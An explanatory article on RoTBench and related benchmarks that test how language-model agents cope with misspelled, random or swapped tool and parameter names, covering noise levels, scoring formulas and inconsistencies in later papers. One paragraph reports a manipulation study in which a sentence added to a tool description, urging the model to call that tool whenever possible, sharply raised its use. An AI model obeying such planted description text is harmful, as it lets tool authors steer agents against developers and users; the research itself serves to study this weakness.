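# Benchmarks for how well language-model agents withstand graded noise in tool names and parameters

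## How a model calls a tool, and how names can mislead it

A large language model produces only text, so it depends on other programs to look up a train time, send an email or read a file. Developers describe each program to the model in writing and let the model ask for one by name. This is called tool use, or function calling, and a model that works through tasks this way is usually called an agent. Since 2024 a small group of benchmarks (standard test sets for comparing models) has examined how far these requests go wrong when the names are misspelled, meaningless or attached to the wrong program. *RoTBench* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024), from Fudan University in Shanghai, set the pattern by giving six models the same requests under five levels of such noise.

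### One complete call

Suppose a user asks what the weather is like in San Francisco. The application sends the model that request and a list of tools, which are functions the model can call. The list gives each tool's name, description and parameters, which are the named inputs the function takes. Each parameter has its own description and is either required or optional. The list below adapts two examples from Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models.

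| Name | Description | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| get_weather | Get the current weather in a given location | location (mandatory): city and state; unit (optional): celsius or fahrenheit |
| get_stock_price | Get the latest trading price of a US-listed stock, in dollars | ticker (mandatory): the stock's symbol, such as AAPL |

A tool call is the model's written request to run one of these functions with particular values. Here a correct one would be:

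```
tool: get_weather
location: "San Francisco, CA"
```

At this point the model has only written a few words in an agreed format. The application reads them, finds the function registered as get_weather and runs it with that location. In the worked example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the result is a line of text, 15 degrees Celsius and partly cloudy, which the application sends back in a second request so that the model can answer the user. The format varies between systems, but the model always writes the call and a program executes it. RoTBench, for example, had four of its six models write a short thought, then the chosen tool under the heading "Action", then the parameters and their values under "Action Input".

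### The label and the description

The program finds the function by comparing the exact name the model wrote with the names it has on file, so a misspelling such as "get_wether" finds nothing, even if the intention is obvious. Names are case-sensitive under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting models to outside tools, so "getUser" and "getuser" would be two separate tools. The description tells the model in ordinary language what the tool does, and the program doesn't use it for matching.

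Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, define a tool as a name, a description, a parameter schema and an implementation. The model never sees the implementation, so it cannot check the other three against the code. It learns about the available tools from their names, descriptions and parameters and from the list of candidates, which together make up the interface. Even the order of the list affects which tool the model uses. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave GPT-4.1 pairs of tools that were identical except for a digit at the end of the name. The model correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the other in 13.6%.

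In principle, a tool's name could be anything. Ye and colleagues call it "essentially a label" and rely on the description to explain what the tool is for. A careful person who saw an odd name above a clear description would just copy the name. In their opening example, a model does worse. A weather tool's name changes from "Get_Weather" to "ABC", and although the function still returns the weather, a model that recognised the tool under its old name now fails to use it properly.

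A model may find nothing about weather among the names and choose another tool, or it may identify the right tool but write a name that is not on the list. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a user wanted to know the likely ages of Maria, Juan and Carlos. The right tool had a clear description but the garbled name "predOict_aTge", and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote "predict_age", which was not on the list. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a related failure: small models invent plausible tool names even when a suitable tool is on the list. Lee and colleagues suspect that the models fall back on naming conventions learned during training, which would explain why unfamiliar names cause trouble.

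A name like "ABC" gives the model no false information. But if "get_weather" and "get_stock_price" trade places while the descriptions stay put, a model that chooses by name has a reason to choose the wrong tool. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) distinguishes RoTBench's swapped names, which can mislead a model, from neutral identifiers assigned by position, which cannot mislead it but leave it with only the descriptions to go on.

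How much models rely on names is disputed. Ye and colleagues concluded that models understand tools mainly through tool and parameter names, and much less through the documentation. Anthropic tells developers that detailed descriptions are "by far the most important factor" in tool performance. The two statements concern different generations of models, and Anthropic's is advice rather than an experimental result. They also don't strictly conflict, since a good description can help a model a great deal and the model can still be misled by a name.

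### How bad names get into real tool lists

Ye and colleagues justify their misspellings by noting that developers sometimes type an extra character, drop one or hit the wrong key, but they give no figures for how often this happens. Such a slip could persist because the program matches a registered name even if it is misspelled, so nothing forces the developer to correct it.

Other names are unclear from the start, because programmers abbreviate out of habit and software generates some names. *986 specify format for tool names*, a proposal for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lists support for machine-generated names among its aims. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a 2025 survey of 1,470 MCP servers (programs that each offer one or more tools), found "web_search", "search_web" and "search_webkr" among the names for web search. Few readers could guess from these names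 how the tools differ.

Duplicate names are better documented, though the counts need careful reading. The Model Context Protocol calls for unique names only within a single server, so an application that pools tools from several servers can end up with duplicates. Microsoft found name collisions among 775 tools, and the name "search" appeared on 32 servers. Wang and colleagues extracted tool definitions from the code of 10,831 servers and report 7,894 cases of repeated names, a figure equal to about 73% of the number of servers. They attribute the repetition to generic names such as "read_file" and "get_data".

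By contrast, Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found that only 0.4% of 2,766 tools from a random sample of servers were repeats, counting a tool as a repeat only if both its name and its description matched another's. Together, the studies suggest that developers often reuse short generic names but seldom reuse descriptions. A model that reads descriptions should therefore be able to distinguish most tools that share a name. But the program that executes the call may still run the wrong one. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that when two tools had the same name, the code editor Cursor ran whichever came first in its list, even if the model had picked the other.

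Finally, developers change tools that are already in use. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, traced the release histories of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. A new name need not hurt a model that receives the current list with every request, but problems start when some of the text it reads is out of date. *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models* (2024) describes models that work from a stored list whose names, parameters or response formats no longer match the live service. A call can then fail even if the model copies the listed name exactly.

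Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) describe a milder version in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, where the list is current but an example inside a description still uses a parameter's old name. To check whether their simulated changes resembled real ones, they reviewed 11 changelog entries from Notion and Stripe, two companies whose services other programs call. Six entries directly matched the simulated changes to descriptions or parameters, and three more resembled the simulated changes to the list of candidates. The other two were larger restructurings outside the study's scope. These entries show that such changes occur, but 11 is too few to tell how common they are.

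### Noise, environments and robustness

In these benchmarks, a change counts as noise only if it affects the interface or its surroundings and leaves what the tools do unchanged. Renaming the weather tool "ABC" is noise, but withdrawing it or making it return a forecast instead of current conditions is not. The percentages from Liu and colleagues therefore measure something broader than noise. Chattopadhyay and colleagues apply the same limit to what they call interface drift, which covers benign changes after deployment that preserve a tool's meaning. Benchmarks do not always keep to this limit. One of RoTBench's levels adds a mandatory parameter to some tools, which gives the model more to do as well as a messier list to read.

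An environment is one version of the test set, with one level of noise. Every environment uses the same requests and only the interface changes, so a difference in scores can be attributed to the noise, allowing for chance. Robustness is how well a model's performance holds up as the interface changes. It is separate from skill. A model that never finds the right tool on a clean list will not find it on a noisy one either, so its score will stay at zero in every environment.

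Deliberate attacks differ from random noise because someone chooses the change for its effect on the model. Faghih and colleagues added one sentence to a tool's description, claiming that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, then used the tool more than seven times as often as an otherwise identical one. Like noise, the edit left the tool's function unchanged. A test with random noise estimates how a model copes with a typical fault of a given kind, whereas an attacker looks for the fault that does the most damage, so a good result on one kind of test does not guarantee a good result on the other.

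A test with a single noise level gives each model two scores, one with noise and one without. Two models can match on both scores yet respond differently to milder noise. For example, two hypothetical models might both get 80% of calls right on a clean tool list and 50% on a very noisy one, but with a few misspellings, one still scores 78% while the other falls to 55%. The first is a much better choice for tool lists with occasional typing errors, but a test run only at the noisy end would rate the two as equal. A graded test also measures the levels in between, so it should show whether performance falls gradually or all at once as noise grows.

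It is hard to arrange noise levels into a real scale. RoTBench moves from misspelled names to meaningless ones, then to swapped ones, and finally mixes the types. These differ in kind as well as in amount, so ranking a swapped name as "more" noise than a random string is the designers' judgement. Ye and colleagues note that the order of difficulty for a model may differ from the one the designers had in mind. If a score rises at a level meant to be harder, the cause may be the scale rather than the model.

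To interpret a robustness score, a reader needs to know what the designers changed, what they scored, and how they compared the models. The designers may have changed only tool names, parameters and descriptions as well, or the task itself. A model can name the right tool and still send it the wrong city, and a benchmark that checks only the name will count that as a success. One table may rank models by their scores under noise and another by the gap between each model's best and worst scores, so the same results can put a different model first in each.

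## How RoTBench builds its five levels of noise

RoTBench starts with a clean set of requests and tools, which its designers corrupt by fixed rules. The set comes from *ToolEyes* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark by largely the same team. For that benchmark, the team assembled 568 working tools and had people who work in seven areas write 382 requests for them. The areas are writing, data analysis, live search, application control, everyday life, database lookups and finance. For RoTBench, the team drew 15 requests at random from each area, 105 in all, so the areas count equally even though data analysis has 26 tools and everyday life has 164.

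ToolEyes has no answer key by design, because two search tools may answer the same question equally well. RoTBench compares each call with a fixed answer, so Ye and colleagues had to label the correct calls by hand.

RoTBench's starting point, the Clean environment, is also tidier than most real tool lists. For ToolEyes, the team excluded tools that cost more than 50 cents a call, failed unpredictably or returned very long results. Reviewers then removed tools that duplicated others, and the team corrected the remaining tools' names and wrote their documentation by hand. In the Clean environment, every tool's name describes what the tool does and every parameter's name describes what it means. Developers who pool tools from several MCP servers rarely have such a list, because names like "search" and "get_data" recur across servers. A drop from the Clean score is therefore a drop from performance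 on a curated list, and may be larger than the drop from an ordinary one.

### The procedure

Ye and colleagues build the other four environments from the Clean one. Set out as an algorithm, the construction runs as follows.

1. Clean: take the 105 requests, each with its original list of tools. This gives 105 cases.
2. Slight, tool names: in each Clean list, pick half of the tools at random. In each picked name, insert, omit or substitute characters, changing at most a third of them. This gives 105 cases.
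3. Slight, parameters: go back to the Clean lists. In every tool, pick half of the parameters at random and corrupt their names in the same way. This gives another 105.
4. Medium, tool names: pick half of the tools in each Clean list. Either reverse the name or replace it with a random string of up to 10 characters, with a 50% chance of each. This gives 105 cases.
5. Medium, parameters: in every tool, pick half of the parameters and do the same, with random strings of up to 5 characters. If a reversed name reads the same as before, use a random string instead. This gives another 105.
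6. Heavy, tool names: shuffle all the names in each Clean list among the tools. This gives 105 cases.
7. Heavy, parameters: pick half of the tools in each Clean list. Either add a new mandatory parameter or shuffle the names of the parameters, with a 50% chance of each. If a tool has fewer than two parameters, always add one. This gives another 105.
8. Union: choose one of the tool-name methods (steps 2, 4 and 6) and one of the parameter methods (steps 3, 5 and 7) at random, and apply both to the same case. This gives 105 cases.

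The parameter added in step 7 has a random name of up to 5 characters. Its description specifies a string of up to 3 characters for the model to supply.

RoTBench builds its 840 cases from 105 requests. Clean and Union use each request once, while Slight, Medium and Heavy use each one twice, once with noise in the tool names and once with noise in the parameters. One case therefore changes the score by 0.95 percentage points in Clean and Union and by half that in the other three levels.

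### The same list under each operator

The list below is an invented example. Suppose a user asks when the next train leaves Lyon for Paris, and the model has three tools.

| Name | Description | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| find_trains | Find departures between two stations | origin (mandatory): departure station; destination (mandatory): arrival station |
| get_weather | Get the current weather in a city | city (mandatory); unit (optional) |
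| send_email | Send a message to an address | address (mandatory); text (mandatory) |

The correct tool is find_trains. The next table shows each tool-name operator applied to the list separately, although a real Slight or Medium case can mix the operators of its level. Half of three tools is 1.5, so the example rounds up to two.

| Level and operator | Trains tool | Weather tool | Email tool |
|---|---|---|---|
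| Slight, insertion | fiCnd_trKains | get_wPeather | send_email |
| Slight, omission | find_trains | get_wathr | sed_emil |
| Slight, substitution | fond_trazns | get_weather | senq_emaik |
| Medium, reversal | sniart_dnif | rehtaew_teg | send_email |
| Medium, random string | find_trains | kV8bTq | wZr3uJm0 |
| Heavy, exchange | get_weather | send_email | find_trains |

Each tool keeps its own description in every row. To get the train times, the model has to write "fiCnd_trKains" in the first row and "get_weather" in the last.

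Parameter noise leaves all three tool names alone. For the trains tool, it could look like this:

| Level and operator | Departure station | Arrival station | Extra parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight, insertion | orYigin | destination | none |
| Slight, omission | origin | destiation | none |
| Slight, substitution | orpgin | destination | none |
| Medium, reversal | origin | noitanitsed | none |
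| Medium, random string | xQ4w | destination | none |
| Heavy, exchange | destination | origin | none |
| Heavy, addition | origin | destination | vKq2 (mandatory): enter the string "k7d" |

A Union case might combine the reversed tool names with the extra parameter. It might also combine "fiCnd_trKains" with "destiation", which are only a few typing errors.

The corrupted names that Ye and colleagues print from the benchmark itself are fairly mild. Besides "predOict_aTge", they show "get_activty_by_ye" for get_activity_by_type, "Nommands" for commands and "ymbols" for symbols. These changes affect 13% to 18% of the characters, well under the limit of a third. But the team chose these examples to show models correcting a name, so they are probably among the more readable ones.

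### Why the descriptions stay the same

Ye and colleagues wrote a description for each parameter they added but left the existing descriptions unchanged. They argue that an inaccurate description makes a tool completely unusable, so it isn't noise that a model should be expected to overcome. This makes sense for the shuffled names, because when every name is wrong, only the descriptions show which tool finds trains. If those were false too, there would be no way to identify the right tool.

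But the argument covers only false descriptions. A description can contain a spelling mistake, become vaguer or mention a parameter's old name and still be usable. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested such changes, but RoTBench does not test them. Its scores therefore apply to lists with bad names and good descriptions, which is the best case for a model that reads the descriptions.

An unchanged description can also reveal the original name. When "symbols" became "ymbols", the parameter's description still referred to the "symbol field" of another service. GPT-4 wrongly wrote "symbols" instead of "ymbols". It might have done so without the description, but the description can only have made the error more likely.

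### How often the noise reaches the correct tool

In 105 cases at each of the Slight and Medium levels, noise changes the names of a random half of the tools, so the correct tool has an even chance of keeping its name. In about 52 of these cases, the only names that change belong to tools the model shouldn't use. That number would usually fall between 42 and 63, so by chance the correct tool may be renamed noticeably more often at one level than at the other. The remaining 105 cases at each level change only parameter names. Altogether, the correct tool keeps its name in about three quarters of Slight and Medium cases.

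Some of these cases may be easier than the Clean ones. If find_trains keeps its name while the other tools become "kV8bTq" and "wZr3uJm0", a model that chooses tools by name has no other meaningful name to confuse with find_trains.

Heavy shuffles every name. A random shuffle of *n* names has a 1/*n* chance of leaving the correct tool with its own name, so with ten tools, the correct tool has a false name in about 94 of the 105 tool-name cases. If Union draws from the three levels with equal probability, the chance that the correct tool's name changes is the average of 50%, 50% and 90%, or about 63%.

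These differences in dose are large enough to produce a falling series of scores on their own. Imagine a model that picks the correct tool 80% of the time when the tool has its proper name and 40% of the time when it has any other name, whether misspelled, random or swapped. All types of tool-name noise are equally harmful to this model. Suppose also that noise in the parameters and in the other tools' names has no effect on its choice. With ten tools on each list, its expected scores would be:

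| Environment | Cases | Correct tool's name changed | Expected tool-selection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 105 | 0% | 80% |
| Slight | 210 | 25% | 70% |
| Medium | 210 | 25% | 70% |
| Heavy | 210 | 45% | 62% |
| Union | 105 | 63% | 55% |

Towards the bottom of the table, the noise becomes more frequent but no more damaging in each case it affects. The Slight score also greatly understates the harm, because the average over all 210 cases falls by only 10 points even though the model loses 40 when the correct tool's name changes. The assumption about parameters is reasonable, since Ye and colleagues found that parameter noise had minimal effect on which tool the models chose.

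Separating the two halves of Heavy changes the order. The imaginary model would score 44% on the half with shuffled tool names, below its 55% in Union. Ye and colleagues found that real models also did better in Union than on that half of Heavy, and they took this as a sign of how much tool names matter. Union often leaves the correct tool's name unchanged and the shuffle seldom does, which could explain at least part of the difference.

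Heavy noise affects the correct tool more often than Slight or Medium noise when it is in tool names, but less often when it is in parameters. At Slight and Medium, every tool has half of its parameter names changed, so a correct tool with two or more parameters always has at least one changed. This matters most when the call needs the changed parameter. A call to find_trains needs both of the tool's parameters, so it always includes a changed one. If a tool had four parameters and the call needed two, the noise would miss both in only one case in six. At Heavy, half of the tools keep all their parameters unchanged, and the correct tool is among them about half the time.

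### Whether the levels form one scale

The levels would test different abilities even if they all had the same amount of noise. A misspelled name still shows what the tool is for, but the model has to copy the misspelling exactly. A random string gives no hint of the tool's purpose, so the model has to rely on the description, but it has no familiar spelling to revert to. RoTBench puts reversed names at the same level as random strings, although a model that can read backwards may recover "find_trains" from "sniart_dnif" and then write the recovered name by mistake, which is the same error as at the Slight level. Shuffled names are all correctly spelled and easy to copy, but nearly all of them are attached to the wrong tool.

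Models could therefore find the levels hard in different orders. A model that chooses tools by name, tolerates spelling mistakes and copies exactly what it sees would do well at Slight, struggle with the random strings at Medium and choose the wrong tool after almost every shuffle at Heavy. A model that chooses by description but tends to correct spelling would lose points at Slight and handle both random strings and shuffled names without trouble. If the levels formed a single scale of difficulty, both models would do worst at Heavy. Real models show some of this variation. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 did worse at Slight than at Medium, and Ye and colleagues traced this to the models' habit of correcting names.

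Unlike the other changes, adding a parameter alters the task. Once find_trains requires "vKq2", a call with only an origin and a destination, which was correct in the Clean environment, is wrong. A model may fail because it overlooks the instruction or withholds a value that the user never mentioned. Developers do add required inputs to real tools, so the test is realistic, but it measures whether a model detects a new requirement and has little to do with misleading names. The correct tool gains an extra parameter in about a quarter of the Heavy parameter cases if it has at least two parameters, and in about half if it has fewer. Between 26 and 52 of the 210 Heavy cases would therefore require an extra parameter, and the overall Heavy score combines them with the rest.

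Researchers were sorting noise into levels before they applied it to tools. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which also came from Fudan University, is a toolkit for testing language software on altered text. Three of its authors later worked on RoTBench. One of its operators inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces a single letter in a word, turning "Ireland" into "Irland", and RoTBench's Slight operators closely resemble it. But TextFlint groups its changes by whether they affect a character, a word or a sentence, which doesn't imply that a new sentence is harder to handle than a wrong letter.

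A higher level of change does not necessarily do more harm. In *PromptRobust*, which RoTBench cites under its earlier name, PromptBench, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked the instructions given to language models at four levels, ordered from simple to sophisticated changes. On average, the two character-level attacks reduced performance by 17% and 21% of its original value, and the two word-level attacks by 31% and 33%. The sentence-level attacks, which added irrelevant text, reduced it by only 11% and 12%. At the fourth level, instructions translated into English from other languages reduced it by 22%. Because these attacks were deliberate, the sizes of their effects are weak evidence about random typing errors.

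The smallest changes can lower scores the most. *DemoNSF* (Dong, Hui and colleagues, 2023) studied programs that pick out details such as places and times from a user's request. The language model T5 scored 95.5 out of 100 on clean requests and 62.4 on requests with typing errors. It scored 81.1 on requests with speech-recognition errors, which the team classed as word-level noise, and between 81.3 and 89.1 when whole sentences became longer, simpler or differently worded.

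Dong and colleagues also tested mixtures of noise, which bear on Union's place at the end of RoTBench's scale. When a request contained character, word and sentence noise together, T5 scored 47.9, lower than with any two of them. A lower score was to be expected, because each mixture of three added another kind of noise to a mixture of two. A Union case in RoTBench instead combines one tool-name method with one parameter method, and either can come from Slight. There are three methods of each type, so nine combinations are possible. Four contain nothing from Heavy, and only one takes both methods from Heavy. A Union case is noisier than a case with either of its methods alone, but it may well be easier than a Heavy case.

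A true scale would keep the type of noise fixed and increase the amount, for example by corrupting one character in a name, then two, then four. Mixtures would still need their own tests. A later benchmark, *ToolRobustBench* (2026), covers both single types of noise and mixtures, and its results show that the weaker component alone is not enough to predict how a model will handle a mixture. Union's single score averages all nine combinations, so it cannot show how the components interact. Scoring the combinations separately would help, but with 105 cases there would be only about 12 for each.

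## Scoring a call in three stages

For each of its 840 cases, RoTBench compares the model's first call with the hand-labelled answer and gives three scores of 0 or 1. The model scores 1 on tool selection if it names the correct tool. To score 1 on parameter identification, it must also name exactly the right parameters, and to score 1 on content filling, it must also give every parameter the right value.

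### The formulas

Ye and colleagues define the scores as follows, with an asterisk here marking the correct answer:

```
Tool selection:            s_TS = I(t = t*)
Parameter identification:  s_PI = s_TS × I(P = P*)
Content filling:           s_CF = s_PI × I(c1 = c1*) × I(c2 = c2*) × ... × I(cN = cN*)
```

I(...) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The tool name the model wrote is t, and P is the set of parameter names in its call. N is the number of parameters the call should fill, and c1 to cN are the values the model gave them. The benchmark averages each score over all the cases in an environment and reports it as a percentage.

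P is a set, so the order of the parameters does not matter, but the model must include every parameter in the answer key and no others. Suppose the key for a question about the weather in San Francisco contains only the location. A model that also sends "unit: celsius" fails at parameter identification, even though the program would run the call and return the right weather.

### Scoring calls by hand

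In an invented Union case, a user asks for the next train from Lyon to Paris. The trains tool is listed as "fiCnd_trKains", and its parameters are "orYigin" and "destination". The table shows the scores for three faulty calls and a correct one.

| Call | Tool | Parameters and values | Tool selection | Parameter identification | Content filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | find_trains | orYigin: Lyon; destination: Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 |
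| B | fiCnd_trKains | origin: Lyon; destination: Paris | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | fiCnd_trKains | orYigin: Paris; destination: Lyon | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | fiCnd_trKains | orYigin: Lyon; destination: Paris | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Call A has the right parameters and values, but its zero for tool selection makes the other two scores zero as well, so it scores the same as a call to send_email would.

If these four calls were the whole test, the model would score 75% for tool selection, 50% for parameter identification and 25% for content filling. The last figure understates how often the model gets values right. Three of the four calls contain the right cities in the right places, but two of them lose credit because of a misspelled name.

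Scores like these are cumulative, because each one includes every failure at the earlier stages. Dividing a cumulative score by the one before it gives a conditional score, which counts only the cases that passed the earlier stages. Here the model identifies the parameters in 50/75 = 67% of the cases where it chose the correct tool. It fills in the values correctly in 25/50 = 50% of the cases where it got both the tool and the parameters right.

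Cumulative content filling is the share of requests for which the first call is right in every detail, which matters most to someone waiting for train times. A developer who wants to know where calls go wrong needs the conditional scores.

### Dividing out GPT-4's scores

GPT-4's 2024 scores make a good worked example, though the model is long out of date. The counts below follow from the percentages Ye and colleagues published.

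| Environment | Cases | Correct tool | Also right parameters | Also right values | Parameters right, given the correct tool | Values right, given the right parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 105 | 84 (80.00%) | 55 (52.38%) | 42 (40.00%) | 65.5% | 76.4% |
| Slight | 210 | 162 (77.14%) | 93 (44.29%) | 75 (35.71%) | 57.4% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 210 | 177 (84.29%) | 113 (53.81%) | 97 (46.19%) | 63.8% | 85.8% |
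| Heavy | 210 | 126 (60.00%) | 69 (32.86%) | 53 (25.24%) | 54.8% | 76.8% |
| Union | 105 | 61 (58.10%) | 41 (39.05%) | 32 (30.48%) | 67.2% | 78.0% |

GPT-4's content-filling score fell from 40.00% in Clean to 25.24% in Heavy because it made more errors in the two earlier stages, tool selection and parameter identification. Once it had the right tool and parameters, it filled in the values correctly about as often in Heavy (76.8%) as in Clean (76.4%). If only tool selection had changed, the Heavy score would have been 60.0% × 65.5% × 76.4% = 30.0%. Tool selection therefore accounts for about 10 of the 15 points lost, and parameter identification for the other 5.

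GPT-4's parameter identification score is 13 points lower in Union than in Clean, entirely because it chose the correct tool less often. When it did choose the correct tool, it identified the parameters slightly more often in Union than in Clean. The Union scores are even more misleading at first sight because every Union case has noise in its parameters, which seems to explain the fall.

These conditional rates come from small numbers of cases. If the cases are independent, the difference between 76.4% and 76.8% has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the close match is partly luck. The fall in parameter identification from 65.5% to 54.8% is also uncertain, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine.

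A conditional score also has a bias that a larger test would not remove. Noise changes which cases reach the last stage, and the ones that still get there may be easier. Suppose 40 easy requests and 40 hard ones reach the last stage in a clean environment, and a model fills in the values correctly for 36 of the easy ones and 24 of the hard ones, or 75% overall. With noise, all 40 easy requests but only 8 hard ones reach that stage, and the model succeeds on 32 of the easy ones and 4 of the hard ones. Its conditional score is still 75%, even though its accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80% on easy requests and from 60% to 50% on hard ones.

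The results by area allow a rough check on whether this happened to GPT-4. Values were much harder to fill in for some areas than others. In Clean, GPT-4 filled in every value correctly in all 11 writing calls that had the right parameters, but in only 3 of 7 such calls in application control. If Heavy noise had mostly eliminated cases from the harder areas, the remaining mix would be easier, but it was slightly harder. Applying the Clean success rates to each mix gives an expected score of about 76% for Heavy and 78% for Clean. The figures by area don't quite add up to the overall scores, and a shift towards easier requests within an area would not show up in this check. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare the same requests in both environments, or give the model the correct tool and test only the later stages.

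### The same scores in later papers

Several later studies report RoTBench scores under the same names, but their descriptions of the scores don't always match their figures. Lee and colleagues, who tried renaming tools to suit small models, used the first two stages. They write that they scored parameters only when the model had chosen the correct tool, which would make the parameter scores conditional. But in their results, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.5% for tool selection, or 52 of 105 cases, and 20.0% for parameter identification. Out of 52 cases, 10 would be 19.2% and 11 would be 21.2%, while 21 out of 105 is exactly 20.0%, so the published score must be cumulative. The conditional score is 21/52, or 40.4%, so a reader who relied on the written definition would think the model about half as good at identifying parameters as it was.

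Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used RoTBench to test a training method in *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments*. Five of them had also worked on RoTBench. Their main text describes parameter identification as "given the correct tool", which again suggests a conditional score, but their appendix uses the cumulative formulas from 2024. Their figures match those formulas, as GPT-4o's three scores in Clean, 85.71%, 50.48% and 31.43%, correspond to 90, 53 and 33 of the same 105 cases.

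*ToLeaP* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 41 models on a collection of tool-use benchmarks that included RoTBench. It defines the three scores only in words, and its definition of content filling, whether the model correctly fills in "the selected tool's parameter values", could describe either kind of score. The figures again suggest that the scores are cumulative. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's parameter score in Clean is 25.71%, which is 27 out of 105 but not a whole number out of the 80 cases where it chose the correct tool.

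All three studies therefore report cumulative scores, whatever their wording suggests. The two definitions can rank models in opposite orders. The table compares the *ToLeaP* results in the Clean environment for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, and ToolACE-8B, which is a quarter of the size and was trained specifically to use tools.

| Model | Tool selection | Parameter identification, cumulative | Parameter identification, conditional |
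|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 80.0% | 39.0% | 48.8% |
| ToolACE-8B | 41.0% | 34.3% | 83.7% |

The larger model has the higher cumulative score because it chooses the correct tool about twice as often. The smaller model has a much higher conditional score, but its 43 cases that reached the second stage may have been easier than the larger model's 84. If one paper reported the cumulative score for one model and another paper reported the conditional score for the other, comparing the two scores would be meaningless.

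The studies also combine the environments differently. Lee and colleagues use only Clean for their main results. Ye, Jiang and colleagues average all five environments with equal weight, even though Slight, Medium and Heavy have twice as many cases as the other two. The weighting makes little difference. GPT-4o's average for tool selection is 78.8% when environments are weighted equally and 78.5% when cases are. Averaging has a larger effect, because it mixes noisy scores with clean ones. Chen and colleagues use the average content-filling score across the five environments for their main comparison, which would give the GPT-4 of 2024 a score of 35.5%, against 40.0% in Clean alone. Two models with the same average can also respond to noise very differently.

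Even identical formulas don't guarantee comparable scores. In Clean, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the correct tool in 75.24% of cases in both the original RoTBench results and those of Ye, Jiang and colleagues. But the later study's scores were lower for parameter identification (33.33%, compared with 47.62%) and content filling (19.05%, compared with 30.48%). RoTBench had the model write its call as text under set headings, while the later study used each model's built-in chat format. That may explain the gap, as may a change in the model that OpenAI supplied under the same name, but neither study tested these explanations.

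The GPT-4o row in the *ToLeaP* results is probably a copy of the scores that Ye and colleagues published for GPT-4 in 2024, since all fifteen match to two decimal places. Chen and colleagues explain that they first filled their working table with results from the original papers and then added their own, so the old scores may have ended up under the new model's name. Ye, Jiang and colleagues reported separate results for GPT-4o, and their scores are noticeably different. For content filling in Medium, for example, they found 36.19%, while the *ToLeaP* row has 46.19%. The *ToLeaP* row should therefore not count as a second measurement of GPT-4o.

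### Exact matching

Every comparison in the three formulas is all or nothing. Ye and colleagues argue that real calls either succeed or fail, and that even a small error can make the whole process fail. This is a good argument for names, because the program looks up a tool by its exact name, but it is weaker for values. A weather service may accept both "San Francisco" and "San Francisco, CA", and an email can express the same message in many ways, but the formula counts only the value in the answer key as correct.

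Exact matching is also harder to pass on calls with more parameters. If a model gets each value right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets every value right in 73% of calls with three parameters and 59% of calls with five. Some other benchmarks give partial credit. Chen and colleagues list two, SealTools and TaskBench, that use an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that the model found. In call B above, one of the two parameter names is right, so its F1 score for parameters would be 50%, while RoTBench gives it zero. Partial credit shows how close a model came, but a call with only half of the right parameters may still fail to find a train.

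People also lose points under this scheme. Three university students who worked from the same tool lists scored 88.57% for both tool selection and parameter identification in Clean, but only 74.29% for content filling. In about one in six of the cases where they had the right tool and parameters, at least one of their values didn't match the answer key. Ye and colleagues don't separate the students' mistakes from reasonable answers that may have been missing from the key. Errors in answer keys are common enough to matter. Chen and colleagues examined more than 3,000 failed cases from their collection of benchmarks and attributed at least 10% of them to inaccurate information in the benchmarks, but they give no separate figure for RoTBench.

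### Only the first call counts

Many of the requests need several calls, but RoTBench's main results cover only the first, because Ye and colleagues considered longer sequences too difficult to compare. The first call therefore has to match the answer key, even if another would also lead to an answer. Some tools must run in a fixed order. A model has to call "search_locations" before "list_properties", for example, because the second tool needs a value that the first returns. The tool lists also let a model ask the user a question, and in application control GPT-4 kept asking for access keys it did not need. Such a question fails at tool selection, just as a call to an unrelated tool does.

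The scores also don't reflect what happens after a mistake. A model that writes "find_trains" for "fiCnd_trKains" will usually get an error message, and it may then copy the name correctly and find the train. If the names are swapped and the model calls the email tool by mistake, the program may send a message that nobody can take back. RoTBench gives both calls zero, although the first causes only a short delay and the second may do lasting harm. Ye and colleagues list the lack of a self-correction test among their work's limitations. In a side experiment, they gave GPT-4 the first two rounds of an exchange and scored the third. Lee and colleagues did the same with other models and note that the earlier rounds can include a failed attempt. Both groups supplied those rounds themselves, so the experiments don't measure how often a model recovers from its own errors.

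Other benchmarks give credit for recovery. The one that Ye, Jiang and colleagues built for their own training method breaks each request into smaller questions and lets the model keep calling tools. The benchmark measures precision, the number of questions solved divided by the number of calls, and completeness, the share of the questions solved. If a request contains one question and the model solves it on the second call, it scores 50% for precision and 100% for completeness. These combine into an F1 score of 67%, compared with 100% if the first call had succeeded.

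*TRAJECT-Bench* scores whole sequences of calls. It measures whether the model chose the right tools, gave them the right values and made dependent calls in the right order, as well as whether the final answer was correct. τ-bench, which Lee and colleagues also used, checks only the outcome, by comparing the database at the end of a simulated customer-service conversation with the state it should have reached. A misspelled name therefore doesn't lower the score if the model corrects it in time, but when a conversation fails, the score doesn't show which call went wrong.

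## What RoTBench found, and what later runs add

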